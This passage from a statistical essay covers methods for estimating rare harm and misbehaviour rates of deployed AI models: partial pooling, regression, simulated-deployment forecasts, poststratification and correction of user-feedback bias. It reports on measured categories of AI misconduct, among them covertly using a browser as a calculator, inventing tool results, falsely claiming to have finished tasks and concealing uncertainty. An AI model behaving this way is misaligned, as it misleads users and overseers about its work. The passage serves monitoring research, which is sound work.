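| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15 | 25.0 | 0.56 | 19 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 25 | 11.4 | 0.36 | 16 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 15 | 7.2 | 0.26 | 9.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 5 | 13.3 | 0.40 | 10.0 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
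| Extremism | 4.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 10 | 5.1 | 0.20 | 6.1 |

The total squared error is about 955, compared with 1,477 for the direct estimates and 1,084 for simple gamma-Poisson pooling. An auditor who reported GPT-5.2's rates unchanged would have a total of about 1,479. The old rates and the new sample are about equally inaccurate alone, and combining them removes about a third of the error.

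The estimate for self-harm, which simple pooling had raised to 11.8, falls to 6.1. The estimates are less reassuring for harms that had become more common. The true rate of hate more than doubled between the two models, but smoothing lowers its estimate from 25 to 21. Emotional reliance rose two and a half times, and its estimate drops from 40 to 23. Extremism rose fivefold, but its estimate is 0.9, the same as its rate before the rise. The regression's 95% interval for extremism runs from 0.2 to 1.9, well below the true rate of 4.6. The direct interval, 0 to 18, contains the true rate but is too wide to be of much use.

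For extremism, almost no plausible count could change the result. Five cases in 20,000 turns would give a direct estimate of 25 per 100,000 but a smoothed estimate of only 1.9. Yet if the true rate were 0.9, fewer than one in 700,000 samples of that size would contain five or more cases. Even OpenAI's full sample of 700,000 turns, with about 32 cases, would give a smoothed estimate of 3.1.

### Letting a category break with its past

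The shape of 4 is an assumption that the auditor can check against earlier releases. Williams and colleagues give rates for nine of the content categories under all four versions of GPT-5, or 27 version-to-version changes. Excluding extremism, the typical change on the log scale is 0.55, close to the 0.53 that a shape of 4 implies. But two of those 24 changes were rises of more than threefold, each with a probability of about 0.2% under the prior. Extremism rose about 18-fold, fell by a factor of 2.5, and then rose more than fivefold. Its earlier rates come from very few cases, so some of that movement is noise.

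These figures suggest a prior that keeps most categories near their previous rates but allows an occasional large change. Suppose the auditor assigns a 90% chance that a category's rate comes from the gamma prior around its previous rate, and a 10% chance that it comes from the broad distribution that simple pooling fitted to all eleven categories. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities according to how well each distribution fits the observed count. For extremism, the results per 100,000 would be as follows.

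| Cases in 20,000 turns | Direct | Prior around the old rate | Mixed prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.9 | 25 |

The mixed prior solves the problem of the five ignored cases. It seldom raises a false alarm, since a category still at 0.9 would produce two or more cases in only 1.4% of samples. However, a category that had risen to 4.6 would produce two or more in only 23% of samples. It would produce none in 40%, and in those samples no prior could detect the rise.

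It also doesn't improve the estimate for hate, which stays at 21. At the old rate, a sample would contain five or more cases 29% of the time, so five cases are weak evidence of a change. The auditor needs more labels to detect the rise.

Another precaution, before smoothing, is to compare each raw count with the count expected at the previous rate. Emotional reliance had eight cases, compared with 2.5 expected at GPT-5.2's rate. A count that high would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, which is unusual enough to investigate even among eleven categories. The smoothed estimate of 23 makes the increase much harder to notice.

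An auditor who wants to know whether harm has increased should also avoid using the previous rate as a prior, because it biases the estimate toward no change. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the true rate of hate rose 2.2-fold, but the direct estimate rose 1.4-fold and the smoothed estimate 1.2-fold.

### Forecasts from simulated deployment

Unlike the previous model's rate, Williams and colleagues' simulations contain information about the new model, because that model writes the replies. The researchers sample conversations from the old model's deployment, keep each one up to a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then grade these replies with the same prompts they will use after release. The method simulates one reply at a time, so it misses how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns, though preliminary tests with longer simulations brought no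 meaningful improvement.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They predicted that simulation would beat two simpler forecasts. One assumed every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, and the other used results from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of difficult real prompts. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the forecast made the observed counts less probable.

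After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They did not make these forecasts entirely before release, but the outcomes could not have influenced them because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered comparison, both of which had favoured simulation. One had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts too weak. In the other, they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

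The table shows the probability of a result at least as favourable to simulation if it were really no better than the alternative.

| Version of the analysis | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final analysis gives no evidence that simulation beats the previous rates overall. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Correcting the copying error reversed an apparent advantage, which shows how much the average depends on a few common categories. Simulation still scores better than Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

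For large changes, meaning those by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Two of the three releases behind those 13 changes were retrospective tests, and half of the errors from Challenging Prompts were ties for extremism. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

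The predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale, mostly because the categories differ so much from one another. GPT-5.2's rates alone have a correlation of 0.88 with GPT-5.4's across the eleven content categories.

Simulation and previous rates tend to be inaccurate for different categories. Simulation was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a good reason to put both predictors in one regression, although eleven categories provide little information for estimating two slopes.

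The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the disguised use of the web browser as a calculator. Simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 was much closer. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

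A forecast that bad would make a smoothed estimate far too low. At the true rate, 20,000 turns contain seven cases of calculator hacking on average. With seven cases and a gamma prior with a shape of 4 centred on 1.7 per 100,000, the smoothed estimate would be 4.3 per 100,000, while the direct estimate would be 35.

Some of the simulation's errors are regular enough to correct. Its harassment forecasts were a little over half the measured rates for both GPT-5.1 (38.6 against 70.4) and GPT-5.2 (29.2 against 56.0). An auditor who scaled up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same proportion would get about 68, much closer to the measured 63.4. Without that correction, using the simulated rates in the running example gives a total squared error of about 1,118, worse than the 955 from GPT-5.2's rates. Harassment accounts for most of the difference. The simulated rates do help with the estimate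 for hate, which stays at 25.

Stress tests need even more conversion, because failure rates on difficult prompts differ from those in ordinary traffic. For each category, Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to fit a line relating the logarithms of the two rates. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic, but the measured rate was 11.4. A line through three points is a weak basis for a prior, although stress tests may still be the only warning of failures that ordinary traffic rarely triggers.

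### Borrowing strength from recent weeks

After release, the best predictor of this week's rate may be last week's. A simple model for borrowing strength over time lets the rate drift:

log rate in week *t* = log rate in week *t* − 1 + ηₜ, with ηₜ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

The estimate for each week is a weighted average of that week's count and the estimate carried forward from earlier weeks. The model averages over many weeks when τ is small and mostly uses the latest count when τ is large.

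A developer that labels 77,000 turns a week would find about 2.8 cases of self-harm a week at the published rate, so an estimate from one week's data would have a relative error of about 59%. If the rate typically drifts by 20% a week (τ = 0.2), the model eventually gives each new week a weight of about 29%, and the relative error falls to about 32%. However, the estimate would lag behind a sudden change. If the true rate tripled, the estimate would rise by only about 37% in the first week and would reach about 2.3 times its old level after four weeks. These figures use a bell-curve approximation, and a model for counts would react somewhat faster because a tripled rate produces more cases.

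A developer knows when it releases a model or changes the system prompt, so it can let τ be much larger in those weeks to stop the statistical model from averaging across the change. The estimates would still be slow to reflect a sudden rise whose cause nobody had noted, such as a new jailbreak (a way of getting round the AI's safeguards) spreading among users.

Williams and colleagues drew the conversations for their simulations from a long period, because a wide window smooths out seasonal patterns. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better, since misbehaviour rates drifted considerably while a single model was in use. An auditor faces the same choice when picking a previous rate. An average over GPT-5.2's whole deployment draws on more cases than an average over its last two weeks, but may describe the start of GPT-5.4's deployment less well.

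### How regression has performed in tests

Researchers have tested these methods in cases where the answer was known. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four small language models on individual topics within larger question datasets in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024). They drew 1,000 samples from each dataset, most with at least 10 questions per topic, and compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full data. Their estimator has the Fay-Herriot form, but with a flexible machine-learning model in place of the straight-line regression.

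The combined method's mean squared error was on average about 30% lower than that of the direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Its intervals were about 20% narrower. Most of the regression's benefit came from knowing which language model was answering and how confident it was, while the subject of the questions added little. On BIG-bench tasks that required exact text answers, however, most topics had plenty of questions, and the combined method's error was 1.6 times that of the direct estimates.

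Fogliato and colleagues also warn against using the method when only a few of the groups matter, because it minimises the average error over all of them. The warning applies to a safety report whose readers care most about self-harm or sexual content involving minors.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) addresses the common situation in which many customers use an AI developer's model and each has too little data to evaluate it for every group of people. The method predicts a group's error rate from the effects of traits such as age and sex, and from other customers' results for the same groups. It then moves the estimates toward these predictions by the amount that minimises Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that uses the data to estimate the estimates' total error.

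In one test, a model trained on Californian census records predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the 50 other states and territories stood in for customers. With a tenth of the data, the method roughly halved the typical error of the direct estimates and helped in 48 of the 50. On speech recognition, it reduced estimation errors by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and data from even one other customer was useful. A developer could likewise use data from some of its products to improve estimates for others. But Khodak and colleagues caution that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" between groups, which can make a model look fairer than it is. The same bias in harm rates would make an unusually dangerous product look ordinary.

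*An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods* (Yavuz and Grekov, 2026) provides evidence about using past data to improve estimates, drawn from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test of American students. NAEP does not publish a state's average for a group with fewer than 62 sampled students. Yavuz and Grekov tested whether models using fewer students could produce better estimates than direct estimates using 62. They took the 2019 mathematics scores of Black eighth-graders in four southern states, treated each state's full sample as the population, and repeatedly drew samples of 43, 20 and 10 students.

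The models using 43 students were more accurate than direct estimates using 62 students in about 94% of comparisons. The best was a Fay-Herriot model that used a random forest, a machine-learning method, and included scores from the previous round of tests. Its average errors were 0.4 to 2.2 points, compared with 3.0 to 5.3 for the direct estimates. The models were still more accurate with 20 students, and several were with 10, although some of those were no longer more stable from sample to sample than the direct estimates.

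This is encouraging for using previous rates, but average test scores probably change far less between rounds than harm rates do between models. Yavuz and Grekov also tested a form of dynamic borrowing, which generally means relying less on old data when they conflict with new data. The mixed prior for extremism works the same way. Adjusting for such conflicts matters more for AI models than for test scores because a model's behaviour can change abruptly.

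The work by Kawano and colleagues is the closest match to harm monitoring. They first use easily obtained predictions to make each group's own estimate more precise, as in prediction-powered inference, and then apply a Fay-Herriot model to these estimates. An extended version also shares information within a taxonomy, so that related groups influence each other most. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar first step but shares information only between neighbouring levels of an ordered trait, such as difficulty.

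The first test was to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, with about 27 labelled questions per type. The typical error of the direct estimates was 8.2 percentage points. Pulling the estimates for all types towards one mean lowered it only to 8.0. Using a good predictor in both steps, the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, lowered the error much further, to 6.1 points. Adding the taxonomy as well lowered it to 5.9.

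They also tried two weaker predictors, the answers of a model specialised in mathematics and those of a small general model. Both predicted phi-4's success on individual questions about equally well. But the general model's answers were much more useful for predicting the average for each type of task, because the specialist did well on mathematics and badly elsewhere. A risk classifier could have the same weakness. If it ranks turns well within each category but is too lenient in one, it will bias the regression's estimate for that category.

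In the second test, Kawano and colleagues treated PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated each reply from 1 to 100, as the traffic of one AI service. The 68,371 replies fell into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 language models and three types of conversation. They sampled 10% of the ratings, about 108 per group, and had a small language model predict the rating of every reply, including the sampled ones. The direct estimates had a typical error of 2.5 points. Smoothing with the predicted ratings reduced this to 2.3, and adding simple facts about each reply, such as its length, reduced it to 1.5. The smoothed estimates' 95% intervals contained the true average 94% of the time. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, these intervals were half as wide as the direct estimates' intervals.

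The taxonomy helped when the predicted ratings were the only predictor, but it made the estimates worse once the model also included the facts about each reply. An auditor therefore can't know in advance which model to use. Kawano and colleagues choose by cross-validation. They divide the sample into five parts, fit each candidate model to four, and compare its estimates with direct estimates from the fifth.

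Those direct estimates also contain sampling error, which makes every candidate model look worse than it is. Without a correction, the reported errors were four times too large, although the method still chose good models. The researchers subtract an estimate of the sampling error and adjust for the chance error that all five parts share because they come from the same original sample. The reported error was then 7% too large.

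None of these studies involved rare events. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be even more useful for rare outcomes, but their check would be hard to apply to such outcomes. In the running example, a fifth of the sample contains about 12 cases, about seven of them sexual content or harassment, so the score would mostly reflect how well each model fits those two categories. At its true rate, self-harm would appear in only about one in seven parts of that size.

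## Reweighting the sample to the whole deployment

Pooling and regression make noisy rates more stable, but they don't correct a sample that contains the wrong mix of traffic. If roleplay makes up half of an auditor's sample but only a tenth of the service's traffic, the sample will overstate the rate of any harm that is especially common in roleplay. Estimating that rate together with those of ten other categories won't correct this, and neither will collecting more turns in the same way. In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, received more than two million replies to a mail-in poll and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt carried every state except Maine and Vermont. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues recount in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* that the magazine had mostly reached its own subscribers and people who owned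 cars and telephones.

Poststratification adjusts for a sample whose mix of traffic differs from the deployment's. The auditor estimates a separate harm rate for each kind of traffic, or cell, then averages the rates, weighting each by its cell's known share of all traffic. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) adds partial pooling, so that cells with few cases still get a usable estimate.

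### An example with three kinds of traffic

In a hypothetical service, 60% of traffic is chat, 10% is roleplay and 30% is coding. An auditor has 10,000 labelled turns from volunteers, half of which are roleplay. Rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Type of use | Share of traffic | Turns sampled | Violations | Direct rate | Smoothed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 60% | 3,000 | 1 | 33 | 38 |
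| Roleplay | 10% | 5,000 | 15 | 300 | 258 |
| Coding | 30% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The raw rate is 16 violations in 10,000 turns, or 160 per 100,000. The poststratified rate is

0.6 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 300 + 0.3 × 0 = 50 per 100,000,

less than a third of the raw rate.

The estimate of 50 is not very precise, with a standard error of about 21. Nearly all of that error comes from chat, where a single violation contributes 20 of the 50. One more violation would add 2 to the estimate if it were in roleplay and 15 if it were in coding. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 2,000 coding turns is compatible with a coding rate of up to 150, which would add 45 to the estimate.

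Poststratification leaves the coding rate at zero, which is almost certainly too low. In the last column of the table, the auditor gives each cell a prior of 50 violations per 100,000 turns, with the weight of 1,000 turns. This adds 1,000 turns and half a violation to each cell, and the overall rate becomes 53 per 100,000. A multilevel model would estimate the prior from the data.

The overall estimate depends on the choice of common value. If the auditor had pulled the three cells towards the raw rate of 160, it would have been 83, because the raw rate reflects the sample's mix, which poststratification is supposed to correct. A multilevel model largely avoids this problem because its baseline describes a typical cell rather than a typical sampled turn.

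### The steps of MRP

An auditor who uses direct rates can use only a few large cells, because each cell needs its own cases. *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) replaces the direct rates with predictions from a multilevel model, which allows many more cells. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applies the method to national polls from before the 1988 and 1992 US elections and compares the state estimates with how the states voted.

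To use this method on AI traffic, an auditor first chooses cells, defined by traits that must be known for every labelled turn and for the traffic as a whole. Five products, 20 languages and ten types of use make 1,000 cells, so a sample of 20,000 turns averages 20 per cell and leaves many cells empty.

The auditor then fits a multilevel logistic model, in which each trait has its own set of effects:

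log-odds of a violation in cell *j* = α + product effect + language effect + use effect.

This requires estimating 35 effects and a baseline instead of 1,000 separate rates. Partial pooling keeps the estimated effect of a language with few turns close to zero.

Next, the model predicts a rate for every cell. Suppose the baseline is 20 per 100,000, the roleplay effect is 1.5 on the log scale (a factor of 4.5) and the Portuguese effect is −0.2 (a factor of 0.82). The predicted rate for Portuguese roleplay is then about 73 per 100,000, even if the sample contains no Portuguese roleplay.

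Finally, the auditor averages the predictions:

estimated prevalence = Σ *N*ⱼ*p̂*ⱼ / Σ *N*ⱼ,

where *N*ⱼ is the number of turns in cell *j* across the whole deployment and *p̂*ⱼ is the predicted rate. Summing over the Portuguese cells alone gives a rate for Portuguese. To get an interval, software repeats the last two steps for thousands of sets of effects that are plausible given the data.

### Harm categories as another level

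The same model can cover all the harm categories at once:

log-odds of category *c* in cell *j* = α + *u*_c + product effect + language effect + use effect + *d*_c,use.

Here *u*_c makes a category more or less common everywhere, and *d*_c,use lets it be unusually common in one type of use. The auditor then averages over the cells separately for each category, weighting each cell by its known share of traffic. Averaging over categories would be meaningless because they have no such shares.

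Leaving out *d*_c,use can badly distort the estimates. Without it, roleplay multiplies the odds of every category by the same factor, and the most common categories largely determine that factor. Suppose the factor is nine, half the sample is roleplay, and fraud actually occurs at 10 per 100,000 in every type of use. The model must match the number of fraud cases in the sample, so it estimates a rate of 18 in roleplay and 2 elsewhere. Reweighting to 10% roleplay then gives a fraud estimate of 3.6, whereas the raw rate would have given the correct figure of 10.

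Including the term helps only if there are enough cases to estimate it, as with the effect that let one category change differently between model versions. The running example has 63 cases across eleven categories and three types of use, an average of fewer than two per combination, and finer interactions would leave even fewer. Gelman warned in 2007 that large numbers of interactions can make regression adjustments highly variable. For the rarest harms, I would want to see the raw and simple poststratified rates beside the MRP estimate, because if the MRP estimate is far from them, the difference may come from other categories' cases.

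### The record in polling

The best-known success of reweighting is a poll that Wang and colleagues ran on the Xbox gaming platform in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. They conducted 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers implied that Mitt Romney, who lost the election, would win in a landslide.

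Wang and colleagues divided the electorate by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 cells with about two respondents each. One multilevel model predicted whether a person supported a major-party candidate, and another predicted which one. They weighted the cells using exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, because the usual government survey doesn't record party. On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the median error was 1.8 points and the mean was 2.5. For women aged 65 and over, whom an Xbox poll hardly reaches, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

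This was one election, and the researchers knew each respondent's party and previous vote, which predict the next vote very well. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* describes an earlier study in which the accuracy of adjusted online polls depended much more on the choice of variables than on the method. Adding political variables to demographic ones improved accuracy. For AI traffic, the type of use and perhaps a user's past violations might serve the same purpose, but an outsider seldom has data on either.

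MRP can also correct apparent trends. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that events during the 2012 campaign changed who answered polls each day more than they changed how people intended to vote. Harm rates estimated from volunteers could swing for the same reason. In the example, if roleplay rose from 50% to 60% of the sample and coding fell to 10%, the raw rate would rise from 160 to 190 without any change in the model or in the service's traffic.

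The results are much less consistent when researchers estimate opinion in every state from one ordinary survey. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, took 89 policy questions that had each been answered by at least 25,000 people and treated those people as the population. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people and estimated opinion in every state from each sample. The average correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.5 for 33 of the 89. MRP still usually did better than the states' own sample averages, which are very noisy in a national sample of 1,500.

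Multilevel regression and poststratification did well on 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research. Its estimates for these questions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true state values, compared with 0.51 for the other questions. Opinion on the 13 questions differed more between states, and facts about each state, such as its presidential vote, predicted the differences better. The estimates improved only slightly when age, sex, race and education were better predictors of individual answers. Buttice and Highton (2013) added on Gelman's blog that it is difficult to tell from a single survey whether the estimates are accurate without knowing the true values.

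For an AI auditor, languages or products take the place of states, and each product's earlier harm rate is probably the best counterpart to a state's presidential vote. Rarity makes the task harder. One way to measure this is the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of all variation in the labels that lies between groups. It averaged 0.024 for the 13 questions on which MRP did well and 0.009 for the others. In the example with chat, roleplay and coding, it is only about 0.0014, even though violations are nine times as common in roleplay as in chat. This is because almost all the variation is between violating and harmless turns within the same group. A group needs roughly (1 − ρ)/ρ units before its own data should get as much weight as the common value, which is about 40 people for the 13 questions, 110 for the others, and 700 turns in the example.

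*Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) vs. survey sample weighting* quotes a case study of large health surveys in which MRP was generally more accurate and more precise than ordinary survey weights. MRP's practical drawback, which deterred Pew, is that it needs a separate model for each outcome, while one set of survey weights works for every question, or every harm category.

### Who needs reweighting

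A developer with complete logs can sample turns at random, which gives the sample roughly the same mix as the deployment. Poststratifying a random sample of 10,000 turns in the example would reduce the standard error of the overall rate by less than 0.1%. The developer may still want the multilevel model for languages and products with little traffic. It would need reweighting only for traffic it can't sample freely, such as conversations from users who have not agreed to let it use their data, and it would still need some labelled turns from similar users.

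Outsiders have only conversations that people volunteered, reports that people chose to file, or old public datasets. They don't know each turn's chance of selection in any of these, so they can't use inverse-probability weights and have to compare the sample's mix with the deployment's instead.

### WildChat as a stand-in for ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has tested how well an outsider could estimate deployment rates using WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users donated the conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers ran their deployment simulation with newer models on about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, without reweighting them, and compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

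Sheahan and Carroll covered five models in a June 2026 post, and Williams and colleagues covered three in their July paper. The two analyses report different figures because they cover different sets of models. Both measure error as the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a prediction of 2 or 8 for a true rate of 4 has an error of 2×.

| Result | June post | July paper |
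| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Average error for misaligned conduct, grader sees the model's reasoning | 3.6× | 2.5× |
| Average error for misaligned conduct, grader does not see it | 4.0× | 3.1× |
| Comparing models within a category | average rank correlation of 0.57 | right about 63.9% of pairs |

The rows on reasoning matter because outsiders usually can't read a model's raw reasoning. In the July paper, the loss of accuracy without the reasoning was not statistically significant. In the June post, the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

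Across all categories, the July paper gives an average error of 2.44× for WildChat and 1.75× for simulations based on recent ChatGPT traffic. With an error of 2.44×, the published self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would be estimated as 1.5 or 9. Some of the error comes from sampling, since 100,000 conversations contain only about four such cases at that rate. In the June post, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether the rate of a harm has doubled.

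The predictions were far worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents and tools, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. The June post reports that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6×, because these six make up most of the eight categories of misaligned conduct. The two figures are probably different kinds of average, one of them dominated by a few predictions that were off by a factor of a hundred or more. The predictions were weak in these categories because few if any of the sampled conversations resembled the long tasks that people now give to agents. About 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of nothing but a greeting.

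GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in its replies to WildChat prompts at a rate similar to that in its real deployment, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those conversations. This is encouraging for outside audits, because old prompts can reveal faults that emerged later.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 flag any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a fixed list of categories. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The researchers aren't sure why, but Petri's scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, that also appear in everyday chat. They also warn that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, could rate OpenAI's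 models too favourably. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

Agreement on rankings is weak evidence about prevalence. A dataset with twice the share of roleplay found in real traffic could double every model's measured rate without changing their order.

An outsider could try to improve on these results by sorting WildChat's conversations by type and language and weighting them to match current use. This might help where WildChat has too few conversations of some kind, such as long ones. But the outsider couldn't check the result, since OpenAI could measure WildChat's errors only by comparing WildChat with private traffic. Williams and colleagues also caution that WildChat may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies' because it came from ChatGPT's predecessors.

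### Correcting user feedback

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are cheaper than any labels, but people are more likely to give one when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested whether a multilevel model could recover the true share of good replies. The study used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored every reply, and counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as good. By that measure, 62.5% of replies were good. The researchers then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some replies. The share of replies rated differed by topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

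The share of positive ratings was 26%, 36 points below the true value. Reweighting by topic raised the estimate only to 36%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 40%. In 50 repetitions of the simulation, that method's interval never contained the true value.

Topic weights fail here because, within each topic, people's reactions affect whether they rate a reply. If 1,000 replies on one topic receive 30 positive and 70 negative ratings, every row of this table fits those counts.

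| Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Share of good replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 17.5% | 60% |
| 3.75% | 35% | 80% |

The auditor has two counts and three unknowns. Ten times as many ratings would not help, because every row would still fit.

Morandi and Viswanathan resolved this with prior information about how people respond. Their best model assumes that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. It allows wide uncertainty around both figures. The model estimated that 55% of replies were good, with an interval of 38% to 72%. Its interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions.

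That result owes something to a well-chosen prior. The simulation drew the satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, so their average was exactly the 7% that the prior assumed. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the correction did harm. The uncorrected ratings were then 2.5 points off, and the corrected estimate was 12.5 points off. (The paper's abstract puts the smallest error of the uncorrected ratings at 25 points, but its results have 2.5.)

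The intervals would be useless for rare harms. An interval 34 percentage points wide may help a developer learn whether most replies are good, but harm rates are a few thousandths of a percent. Uncertainty about response rates also makes the estimate just as uncertain. If experts confirm five user reports of extremism in a million turns, the true rate is 5 per 100,000 when users report a tenth of such replies and 50 per 100,000 when they report a hundredth. Users who asked for extremist material may report none of it. Confirmed reports therefore give little more than a minimum for the rate.

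### Where reweighting fails

Weights can't correct for traffic that is entirely missing from the sample. Suppose a fifth of a service's traffic comes from agents, the sample contains none of it, and the rate in the rest is 50. A multilevel model will predict the agents' rate, but only from the general spread between cells. If that spread is 1.1 on the log scale, as it is between the published harm categories, and a typical cell has a rate of 50, the agents' rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 430. The overall rate would then be between 41 and 126. An auditor who used only the central prediction would report 50 and leave out this uncertainty. WildChat's large errors on agentic categories suggest that missing traffic can matter a great deal.

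The problem is harder when something the auditor has not measured affects which turns enter the sample. MRP assumes that, within a cell, sampled turns are like unsampled ones. If people are half as likely to share a violating conversation as a harmless one of the same type, every cell's measured rate is about half the true rate, and so is the weighted average. Finer cells help only if they separate people who share from people who don't. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they extend their evaluation method to deployment by reweighting benchmark questions to match the mix in real use. They assume the model does as well on a given kind of question in deployment as in the benchmark. They derive the theory for this extension, but their experiments don't test it.

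Cross-validation can't detect the problem either, because the held-out data have the same bias. In Morandi and Viswanathan's test, the model that reweighted by topic predicted the ratings almost as well as the best model, but its estimate of the share of good replies was off by 26 points. A small random sample with expert labels would reveal the bias, but only the developer can draw one. An outsider can at least show how much the estimate changes if violating turns are more or less likely to enter the sample than harmless turns in the same cell. If they are between half and twice as likely, a measured rate of 50 per 100,000 means a true rate of 25 to 100 per 100,000.

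The weights may also be wrong. In the three-cell example, every percentage point of traffic that moves from chat to roleplay adds 2.7 per 100,000 to the estimate. An outsider who knows only that coding is 30% of traffic and roleplay is between 5% and 15% could get an estimate anywhere from 37 to 63 per 100,000. MRP also needs the share of traffic in each combination of use and language, but developers sometimes publish only the separate totals for uses and languages. Raking can work with those totals, adjusting the sample's weights until the sample matches each one, but it can't show whether roleplay in Portuguese is more common than the two totals imply.

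A developer's own traffic shares usually come from a classifier that sorts conversations by type. Its mistakes distort the estimate less if the same classifier also sorts the labelled sample, because "roleplay" then means the same thing in the rates and in the weights. If volunteers label their own conversations, the two definitions can differ, and the developer would then apply the rate for one kind of traffic to the share of another.

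The shares also go out of date. Four-year-old weights still worked for the Xbox study, but an electorate changes slowly. Williams and colleagues list several things that can change how people use an AI system, including new applications, world events, new tools, privacy changes and the seasons. If roleplay fell from 10% to 5% of traffic and chat took its place, the true rate in the example would fall from 50 to 37, but an auditor using the old shares would still report 50.

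## Whether the stated uncertainty is right and how to publish it

Pooling, regression and reweighting all give an interval with each estimate, usually narrower than the direct interval. The narrower interval is better only if it contains the true rate as often as it should, and "95%" is a weaker guarantee after pooling than before.

### Average coverage and coverage for one category

An exact interval contains a category's true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that rate is. Pooled intervals usually aim at 95% coverage averaged over all *k* categories:

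(1/*k*) Σ P(interval *i* contains *p*ᵢ) ≥ 0.95.

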